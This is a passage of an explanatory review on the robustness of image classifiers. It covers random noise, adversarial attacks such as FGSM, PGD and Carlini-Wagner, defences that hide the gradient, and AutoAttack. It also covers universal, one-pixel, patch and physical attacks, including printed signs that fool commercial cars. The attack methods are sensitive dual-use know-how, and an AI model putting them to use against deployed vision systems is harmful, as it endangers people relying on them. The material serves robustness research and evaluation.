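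The curvature condition is very strict for fully random noise (m = 1). On ImageNet, it requires the radius of the balls to be more than 750,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues could not measure the curvature in all dimensions, so they estimated it on two-dimensional slices. For one classifier, the estimate met their condition when m was a thousandth of n. The theorem therefore does not establish that real networks follow the rule for fully random noise.

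Their experiments covered the cases in between, with subspaces ranging from the full space down to a hundredth of its dimensions. They tested LeNet, a small early network, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, and two VGG networks on ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The ratio of measured to predicted length averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 in every case, although for LeNet on digits it varied considerably from image to image.

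VGG-F, one of the two VGG networks, correctly classified an image of a cauliflower but labelled it "artichoke" after each of three perturbations. The random noise needed to change the label was plainly visible, the perturbation sought in ten random dimensions was much fainter, and the fully aimed one was fainter still. In another demonstration, the perturbation consisted only of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes. The altered picture looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

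### Accuracy as σ grows

Rusak and colleagues drew one Gaussian noise sample for each ImageNet photograph and scaled it up until an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified the photograph. The median length of the scaled noise was 39.0, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.10, between the first and second severities of ImageNet-C. Uniform noise gave almost the same median, 39.1. The linear calculation predicts this agreement, because a sum of thousands of independent numbers is close to normal however each one is distributed.

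Ordinary networks make far more errors at the higher severities. In tests by Ford and colleagues, Inception v3 averaged 40.3% accuracy over the five severities of Gaussian noise, and scored 38.7% under shot noise and 38.0% under impulse noise. On CIFAR-10-C, an ordinary Wide ResNet with 95% clean accuracy scored 59.3% under shot noise and 53.3% under impulse noise.

Newer networks classify noisy images more accurately. Kim and colleagues tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet with Gaussian noise of σ between 0.2 and 0.44, which runs from just above the third severity of ImageNet-C to beyond the fifth. Many of the models were vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and combine information across them. The first four models in this table were trained on a larger labelled dataset, then trained further on ImageNet. The last one started as CLIP.

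| Vision transformer | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy in noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 75.5 | 40.3 |
| Small | 81.4 | 62.4 |
| Base | 84.5 | 71.2 |
| Large | 85.8 | 76.6 |
| Base, from CLIP | 85.3 | 67.1 |

The large model is ten points more accurate than the tiny one on clean images and 36 points more accurate on noisy images. The CLIP model is slightly more accurate than the ordinary model of the same size on clean images but four points less accurate on noisy ones.

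Kim and colleagues trace this weakness to a preprocessing step that subtracts a constant from each colour value and divides the result by another. CLIP's divisors are about 0.27, while many other vision transformers use 0.5, so the same noise is nearly twice as large when it reaches CLIP's first layer. To test this explanation, they further trained six sets of CLIP weights to recognise 37 breeds of cats and dogs. Using 0.5 instead of the original divisors improved accuracy in noise for every set, raising the range from 54–76% to 76–87%.

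That experiment is better evidence than the accompanying theorem. The theorem bounds the network's worst-case response, and dividing by a smaller number scales up the image as much as the noise. The divisor explains only part of the gap, since two ordinary vision transformers of the same size scored 89% and 93% in the same test.

Kim and colleagues also compared ways of combining neighbouring values inside a network. Averaging four values halves the standard deviation of the noise. Taking the largest of the four, a common alternative, raises the result by about one σ in a uniform area. When they trained ResNet-50 from scratch with averaging in its first stage, accuracy on noisy photographs rose from 27% to 43% for aircraft models, but only from 26.1% to 26.8% for bird species.

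Their advice to choose larger patches has weaker support among the pretrained models. They judged robustness by how far a model's rank improved under noise, which favours models that rank low on clean images. Vision transformers with larger patches lost about as many percentage points of accuracy as those with smaller patches, or slightly more.

CLIP can classify ImageNet images zero-shot, meaning without further training on ImageNet, by picking the class name whose text best matches the image. Used this way, it can lose little or almost all of its accuracy, depending on the strength of the noise. Liu and colleagues used noise levels meant to represent realistic photo editing and found that the accuracy of a large version of CLIP fell only from 68.4% to 66.0%. The accuracy of Meta's DINOv2, which learns from images without labels and was tested with a simple classifier on top, fell from 86.6%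 to 85.7%. On food photographs, which the models had to sort into 101 dishes, the same noise lowered the accuracy of each by about five percentage points.

In *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026), by contrast, a smaller version of CLIP scored only 11% to 13% under the three types of noise, probably tested only at severity 5. Further training on labelled photographs probably also explains part of the gap between these scores and the 67% in the table, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to separate the causes.

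### Training and testing in the same noise

An obvious remedy is to add noise to the training images. It helps: Rusak and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on a mixture of clean images and images with σ = 0.5, and the median length of noise that caused an error rose from 39.0 to 74.8. Clean accuracy barely changed. But even a network that trains on exactly the noise it will meet makes many errors on new images. Ford and colleagues trained and tested networks at matching noise levels, with these results:

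| Images | σ | Accuracy on noisy training images (%) | Accuracy on noisy test images (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 100 | 94.8 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.075 | 100 | 90.4 | 9.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 99.9 | 77.5 | 22.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 99.4 | 62.2 | 37.2 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 89.0 | 73.9 | 15.1 |
| ImageNet | 0.4 | 78.3 | 65.2 | 13.1 |
| ImageNet | 0.8 | 65.2 | 54.0 | 11.2 |

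Networks probably reach near-perfect training scores on CIFAR-10 by memorising the training images. Noise moves an image along the line to any other given image by a random amount with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. Two CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values typically differ by nine brightness steps are a distance of 2 apart. At σ = 0.15, a program that had stored both would mistake a noisy copy of one for the other less than once in ten billion times. A network can therefore learn to recognise the 50,000 training images through the noise without learning what a noisy cat looks like in general. To classify a test image, which it has not stored, it must find features of the class that survive the noise.

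ImageNet has about 25 times as many training images as CIFAR-10, and the networks did not come close to memorising them in noise. Training and test accuracy both fell as σ rose, and the gap between them was no larger than the 15.6 points that Ford and colleagues found for an ordinary network on clean images. ImageNet's photographs are also larger, which gives a network more pixels per object to average over. This probably explains why accuracy was higher on ImageNet at σ = 0.4 than on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25.

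The remaining errors are spread across many images. For a CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least 0.1% across random draws of noise.

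## How is an adversarial perturbation computed, and how much accuracy does it take away?

Random noise produces a misclassified image only by chance. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can search directly for a perturbation that causes an error. This search usually succeeds without changing any pixel by more than a few brightness levels. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the network's output.

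### The smallest change that alters the label

Szegedy and colleagues stated the task in 2013 as an optimisation problem. Given an image $x$ with $n$ values and a wrong label $l$, find the change $r$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range. The condition on the label makes the problem hard. The predicted label is constant over large regions and jumps at the decision boundary, so it gives an algorithm no hint of which way to move. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For most classifiers this is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_l$, where $p_l$ is the probability the network assigns to label $l$. The loss varies continuously with the image, and it is low when the network is close to answering $l$. The new problem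 is

$$\text{minimise } c\,\|r\| + \text{loss}(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the size of the change counts. They solved the problem for different values of $c$ with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm, to find the smallest change that produced the label $l$. The change they found is only approximately the smallest, because a network's loss can have many separate low points.

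For AlexNet, the typical change over 64 examples was 0.0065 per value, less than two brightness steps, and the network labelled every altered picture in the paper's illustration an ostrich. On MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel grey images of handwritten digits, a small network that misclassified 1.64% of the test digits misclassified every training digit after computed changes that averaged 0.058 per value.

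### The fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS search is slow because it evaluates the network many times for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single calculation. They fixed the budget ε and asked which change within it raises the loss for the correct label $y$ the most. Write $J(x, y)$ for that loss and $g$ for its gradient, the list of slopes that give how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to adjust the weights, yields all $n$ slopes in one pass through the network. For a small change $\delta$,

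$$J(x+\delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + g_1\delta_1 + \dots + g_n\delta_n$$

An l-infinity budget lets the attacker choose each $\delta_i$ separately between −ε and ε. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the full size ε and the same sign as $g_i$, so the best change is

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, however little that value affects the prediction. Under an l2 budget, the best change is the loss gradient rescaled to length ε.

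Take a linear classifier with two classes and an input of 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. Its score is $s = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, and the probability of the correct class is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose that the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.02 and the score is +1, so the probability of the correct class is 0.73. The loss falls as the score rises, so its slope at each position has the opposite sign to the weight there. FGSM lowers the values with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, and each value takes $\varepsilon|w_i|$ off the score. With ε = 0.03, the total is

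$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|) = 0.03 \times 0.02 \times 3072 \approx 1.84$$

The score drops from +1 to −0.84 and the probability of the correct class falls from 0.73 to 0.30, so the classifier now gives the wrong answer. Each value changed by less than eight brightness steps. A change of 0.017 per value, just over four steps, would have been enough to cause the error.

The calculation is exact for a linear classifier. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to a simple one that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

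### The panda and the digits

The best-known example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google, labelled correctly. Adding an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.007, equivalent to one brightness step, made the network classify it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. One photograph shows that such errors exist, but measuring the error rate requires a whole test set.

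On the MNIST test digits, with ε = 0.25, a classifier without hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A maxout network, a deeper model whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images.

These budgets are large. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white and is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues consider it fair for MNIST because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits easily. Their CIFAR-10 figure comes from images with rescaled pixel values, so its ε is not directly comparable with the 8/255 commonly used today.

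### Projected gradient descent

FGSM applies the slopes at the original image to the whole step. In a deep network the slopes change along the way, so one large step can miss an error that several small ones would reach. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a multi-step version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack. It works as follows:

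1. Start at a random point within the budget, by adding to each pixel value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget. Any value that is now more than ε from the original goes back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back into the valid range.
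4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection a fixed number of times.

If $\Pi$ stands for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

A pixel with a value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, a budget of 8 and a step of 2 must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and its slope is positive, the first step takes it to 107. The second would take it to 109, so the projection cuts it to 108. If the slope then turns negative because the other pixels have moved, the next step takes the value down to 106.

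Different starting points can lead to different final images, so a careful evaluator runs the attack several times and counts the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images per dataset. The runs ended at many distinct points, but with very similar losses and no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find points with much higher loss than PGD does, though a higher loss does not always mean the network misclassifies the image.

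### Targets and minimum distance

An untargeted attack changes the image to raise the loss for the correct label, and it succeeds if the network predicts any wrong label. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for one chosen label and must make the network predict it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, prefer targeted attacks on ImageNet because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman is a minor error. Robust accuracy uses the untargeted definition, since it counts every wrong label as an error.

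FGSM and PGD maximise the loss within a fixed budget. Other methods keep Szegedy and colleagues' original aim of finding the smallest change that alters the prediction. For each image, the size of that change shows whether the network resists the attack at any given budget, because the attack succeeds at every budget at least that large.

*DeepFool* (2015), by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, treats the network as linear near the current image. For a linear score $s(x) = w^\top x + b$, the shortest path to the decision boundary has length $|s(x)|/\|w\|_2$ and runs along $w$. DeepFool takes that step, recomputes the linear approximation at the new point and repeats until the label changes.

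Carlini and Wagner minimise $\|\delta\| + c \cdot h(x+\delta)$, where $h$ depends on the network's raw scores $Z$, before the softmax. For a target class $t$,

$$h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ 0\Big)$$

This quantity is zero once the target has the highest score. A search over $c$ finds the smallest value that still produces the target label. The attack is slow, but it finds small perturbations. On Inception v3, its untargeted perturbations had an average l2 norm of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool.

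They also compared attacks under the l-infinity norm on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 had classified correctly. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that succeeded and, in brackets, the average size of the change.

| Attack | Easiest target class | Random target class | Hardest target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Several small gradient-sign steps | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
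| Carlini and Wagner | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

A single gradient step is enough to make a network misclassify an input, but it almost never produces the label the attacker wants. With several steps, the attacker can obtain nearly any label.

### What is left of an ordinary network's accuracy

The errors that were easiest to cause in that table needed an average change of one brightness step, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. Mądry and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST to 99.2% accuracy, and FGSM alone reduced its accuracy to 6.4% at ε = 0.3.

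Stronger attacks can reduce accuracy to zero. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with very wide layers, on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy fell from 94.78% on clean images to 0% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale images of clothing in ten classes, using PGD with 20 steps, three restarts and ε = 0.1. The network correctly classified 91.61% of the clean test images and none of the 10,000 attacked ones. After the first PGD step, it already misclassified most of the images that Durgule tracked step by step.

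Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time. The attacked networks do worse because the attack changes each image to push the network's prediction away from the correct label.

### Upper bounds and lower bounds

A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because the attack may have missed a perturbation that causes an error. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and measured its accuracy at 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, all with the same budget of 8/255.

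A proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. Such proofs are much harder to obtain, but for one MNIST network the two bounds are close. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports 93.96% accuracy under its strongest attack at ε = 0.3, and the network's developers had proved at least 93.32%. At the time, no provable method came close to the measured robustness of the best CIFAR-10 networks at large budgets, so attacks were the main evidence for those networks.

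### Defences that hide the gradient

A developer can raise a network's measured accuracy under attack without making it more robust, by making the gradient useless to the attacker. Carlini and Wagner showed this for defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The method divides the network's scores by a constant, such as 100, before the softmax during training, but not when the network is in use. The network learns to compensate by producing much larger scores. In their test, the total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482 on average.

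Large scores make the gradient vanish. With two classes, $y$ for the correct one and $r$ for its rival, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x J = -(1 - p_y)\big(\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_r\big)$$

If the correct class's score leads by 4, then $p_y$ is 0.982 and the gradient is small but usable. If every score is 100 times larger, the lead is 400 and $1 - p_y$ is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, so FGSM and PGD have no direction to move in, although the network's answers and decision boundary are unchanged. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses the raw scores, so rounding in the softmax does not affect it, and it succeeded on every image. The distilled CIFAR-10 network did require larger perturbations than an ordinary one, with an average l2 length of 0.60 instead of 0.33.

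Athalye and colleagues found the same problem in many newer defences. They examined nine from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. Their new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets the defenders had chosen. The table gives one example of each way a defence can obscure the gradient, with its robust accuracy before and after the new attack.

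| What obscures the gradient | Example | Way round it | Defenders' figure | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A step with no usable slope | Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Substitute a smooth function when computing the gradient | 50% | 0% |
| Randomness at test time | Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Average the gradient over many random draws | 32.8% | 0% |
| A very long chain of calculations | PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | Substitute a simple function for the whole chain | 46% | 9% |

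Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the value usually leaves the row unchanged, so the slope of the encoding is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answer but replaced it with a gradual ramp to compute the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to an input that the network misclassifies. The defenders had reported 80% accuracy under attack when they combined the encoding with training on adversarial examples. The new attack reduced this to 30%, which is lower than the same kind of training achieves without the encoding.

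The paper that introduced the random resizing defence dismissed a stronger attack that covered more random patterns as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient over random draws made it feasible.

Several warning signs point to a hidden gradient:

- A single step succeeds more often than many steps.
- An attack without access to the weights does better than one with access. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, examples made on another network had already lowered accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% under the defenders' own white-box attack.
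- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.
- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy down to zero.

The last sign can reveal impossible results, such as a published robust accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.7 that Mądry and colleagues point to, which was measured only with FGSM. An attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

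The absence of these signs does not prove that a network is robust. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask defenders to test adaptive attacks, designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. To prove a network robust, the defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single successful attack refutes the claim.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

An adaptive attack takes skill and effort, and a defender has little incentive to find a good one. Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning. They traced PGD's failures partly to its fixed step size and partly to the cross-entropy loss, which vanishes when scores are large. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correct only if all four fail:

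- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** begins with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far.
- **Auto-PGD with a score ratio** uses the same steps with a different loss and aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** searches for the shortest change that alters the label.
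- **Square Attack** uses no gradient. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The score ratio divides the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In its untargeted form, with $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for those two scores, it is

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

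Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies the top and bottom alike and leaves the ratio unchanged, so large scores cannot hide it.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers on defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, which had originally been tested using PGD with 180 restarts, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher. The table gives robust accuracies in per cent for five CIFAR-10 networks, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031. The networks are named after the researchers who proposed the defences.

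| Network | Original paper | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, score ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Chan and colleagues | 15.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

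Pang and colleagues' network kept 89.5% accuracy under one attack and none under another. On Xiao and colleagues' network, random search lowered accuracy more than any of the three gradient methods did, which is a warning sign of a hidden gradient. Accuracy under all the attacks combined can also be lower than under the best single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images. Auto-PGD with the score ratio was the most reliable single attack, never more than 12 points behind the best.

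Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard on AutoAttack and have listed more than 120 models. Developers may design defences that happen to defeat a fixed test, so the organisers restrict which models may enter and accept results from adaptive attacks by outside researchers, especially where AutoAttack flags that its accuracy figure may be too high.

### PGD evaluation in 2026

Durgule recorded the loss at each step of a PGD attack on two Fashion-MNIST networks, one trained on adversarial examples with ε = 0.1 and the other with ε = 0.2. Their average losses at the end of the attack were close, at 0.39 and 0.44, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that networks with similar loss curves can differ greatly in robustness.

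The loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, which weakens the comparison. The two networks had robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3% at that budget, so one would expect similar curves. The experiment does show that robustness at one budget is a poor predictor of robustness at a larger one. It covers a single small architecture, and Durgule did not run AutoAttack.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, found a flaw in PGD's objective. PGD raises the cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct class, but the prediction changes only when another class becomes more probable than the correct one. In their example, the network still classified one altered image correctly, with a probability of 30.3% for the correct class and 20.2% for its strongest rival, and the loss was 1.196. Another altered version of the same image had a lower loss, 1.057, but the network misclassified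 it, giving the correct class 34.7% and a rival 57.5%. Maximizing the loss would therefore select the first image over the one that fools the network.

They compared PGD with other attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained on adversarial examples and found that 1.5% to 3% of cases were of this kind. Their own attack, SDM, first lowers the probability of the correct class and in later stages raises that of the most likely wrong class. On a ResNet-34 trained on PGD examples, with a budget of 8/255, PGD succeeded on 56.6% of images, Auto-PGD on 57.3% and SDM on 58.8%.

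The gap was wider on a ResNet-34 trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training, where PGD succeeded on 48.5% of images and SDM on 54.4%. Carlini and Wagner's attack reached 53.7% on that network with the same budget. Most of SDM's gain over PGD there probably comes from comparing the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class, which Carlini and Wagner's loss already did in 2016. SDM performs about as well as the full AutoAttack, and the two together succeed on more images than either alone.

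## What other changes can be chosen to fool a network?

PGD and AutoAttack search for a separate perturbation for each image and let every pixel change a little. An attacker can also reuse one perturbation on many images, recolour a few pixels completely, put a sticker in the scene, rotate the photograph or shift its colours. Some of these attacks change pixels by far more than 8/255, although a person still recognises the object. Robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore does not measure resistance to them.

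### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation $v$ that changes a network's answer on most photographs. For a budget $\xi$ and a target share $1-\delta$ of images, it must satisfy

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}\big(f(x+v) \neq f(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of training images one by one. If adding $v$ to an image leaves the label unchanged, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that pushes the image across the decision boundary. It adds that change to $v$ and projects the result back into the budget. It repeats the pass until $v$ changes enough labels.

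With 10,000 training photographs and an l-infinity limit of 10 brightness steps, the perturbation changed the label of 78% to 94% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, depending on which of six networks was attacked. The search had not used any of the validation photographs. These percentages count every changed label, including those of images that the network had already misclassified. Even a search on 500 photographs, fewer than one per class, produced a perturbation that changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels on new images.

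The perturbations also transfer between networks. One computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels given by each of the other five networks, and one computed on GoogLeNet changed 39% to 46%. An attacker can therefore prepare a perturbation without seeing the image and sometimes without access to the network. This attack is weaker than PGD, which computes a new perturbation for each image, and its size limit is two and a half times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet.

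### A few pixels

Sparse attacks limit how many pixels may change (the l0 measure) but let each changed pixel take any colour. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes an attack that changes a single pixel. It uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it in rounds. Each of the 400 candidates consists of a position and three colour values. Each round combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, and a new candidate replaces an old one only if it works better. The search needs the network's probabilities but not its weights.

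The paper's best-known figure, a 68% success rate, comes from an altered version of the CIFAR-10 test set and includes images that the networks misclassified even before the attack. On original test images that the networks classified correctly, changing one pixel caused an error on 23%, 31% and 35% of images for the three networks. On 150 ImageNet photographs, the attack succeeded against AlexNet 16% of the time.

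One pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 image but only a fifty-thousandth of an ImageNet photograph at the usual size. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* and concluded that one-pixel attacks work better on low-resolution images and shallow networks, where each pixel has more influence. They also criticised the field for relying on small, simple datasets.

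Fooling a network on larger photographs takes more changed pixels, but still very few. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) applied sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of three few-pixel attacks, to an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The network's accuracy was 17.6% after the attacks changed 20 of the 50,176 pixels, 2.6% after 50 and 0.3% after 100. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, changing five pixels lowered an ordinary network's accuracy to 5.7%, and changing ten lowered it to 0.1%.

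The gradient predicts the effect of a change poorly here because it gives the slope at a pixel's current colour, while the attack may change that colour to black or white. On the ImageNet networks, the effect that the gradient predicted for a pixel barely correlated with the real effect (between −0.21 and 0.04). The paper's own attack therefore uses the gradient only to choose which pixels to try swapping and what colours to give them. It then runs the network on the changed image and keeps a swap only if it makes the network favour the correct class less. When the attack kept every swap it tried, it failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images.

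### Patches and printed objects

An attacker who doesn't need to hide can replace part of the image entirely. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a round sticker that makes a classifier report a chosen class, such as "toaster", whatever else is in the picture. If $A(p, x, l, t)$ is the image $x$ with patch $p$ pasted at location $l$ after a rotation or rescaling $t$, the best patch is

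$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\Big[\log \mathbb{P}\big(\text{toaster} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

"Adversarial Patch" describes a sticker optimized by gradient steps on many photographs, with a new random location, size and angle each time. VGG16 classified a photograph of a table with a banana on it as a banana with 97% confidence. When the printed sticker was also on the table, VGG16 classified the photograph as a toaster with 99% confidence.

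Brown and colleagues also pasted patches of different sizes into test images, using 400 images for each size. The trained patches, including one trained on four networks and tested on a fifth, worked much better than a picture of a real toaster of the same size. In a commercial phone app, however, the printed sticker worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. Brown and colleagues argue that the patch works because an ImageNet classifier has to choose one label even when a photograph contains several objects, so the patch only needs to be more conspicuous to the network than anything else in view.

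A printed attack also has to keep working when the lighting, distance or camera angle changes. Averaging over random transformations, as in the formula above, makes that more likely. The method comes from work in which Athalye, Engstrom and two co-workers 3D-printed a turtle that networks classified as a rifle from different angles and distances. Brown and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio in which printed adversarial images still fooled classifiers under different lighting and at different orientations. Evtimov and other researchers made classifiers misread stop signs by covering the sign with a printed poster or adding a few stickers.

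Those experiments tested classifiers rather than complete products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) used printed signs to consistently fool a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, without access to the system's internals. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks against several commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall success rates were much lower than research on academic models had suggested. One likely reason is that many commercial systems store a sign and its location after recognising it. To hide a stop sign from such a system, an attack has to work throughout the car's approach, because the system needs only one correct reading to store the sign.

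### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width and height. Each change has only three parameters (an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift), so they could try a grid of 775 combinations on every image and keep the worst. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks in per cent.

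| How the change is chosen | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One at random | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| Worst of ten at random | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of the whole grid | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Rotations and shifts can be either corruptions or attacks. When someone holds a camera carelessly, the angle is roughly a random one, and the CIFAR-10 network still classifies 61% of such images correctly. Someone who tries ten angles and keeps the one that fools the network can lower its accuracy to 20% without knowing its weights. The changes come from the same set in both cases, so the difference in accuracy comes from how they are selected.

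The gap between the average and the worst case also depends on how errors are spread over images. If every CIFAR-10 image had the same 39% chance of an error under a random change, only 0.7% of images would be classified correctly in all of ten tries. The measured figure is 20%, so some images must be much more fragile than others. Engstrom and colleagues also found this unevenness when they counted errors on the grid. Most images had only a few harmful positions, but a significant fraction had errors at a fifth of the positions or more.

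On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using gradient steps to choose an image's rotation angle and shift did no better at fooling networks than a single random draw. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against them and found many separate peaks, most of them low, so gradient ascent tends to stop at a low one. PGD on pixel values rarely has this problem.

Rotating or shifting an image also pushes some of it out of the frame, which might explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by training and evaluating networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. The worst position on the grid still lowered accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. When they added l-infinity perturbations to rotated and shifted images, the combined loss of accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

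### Colour, shape and perceived similarity

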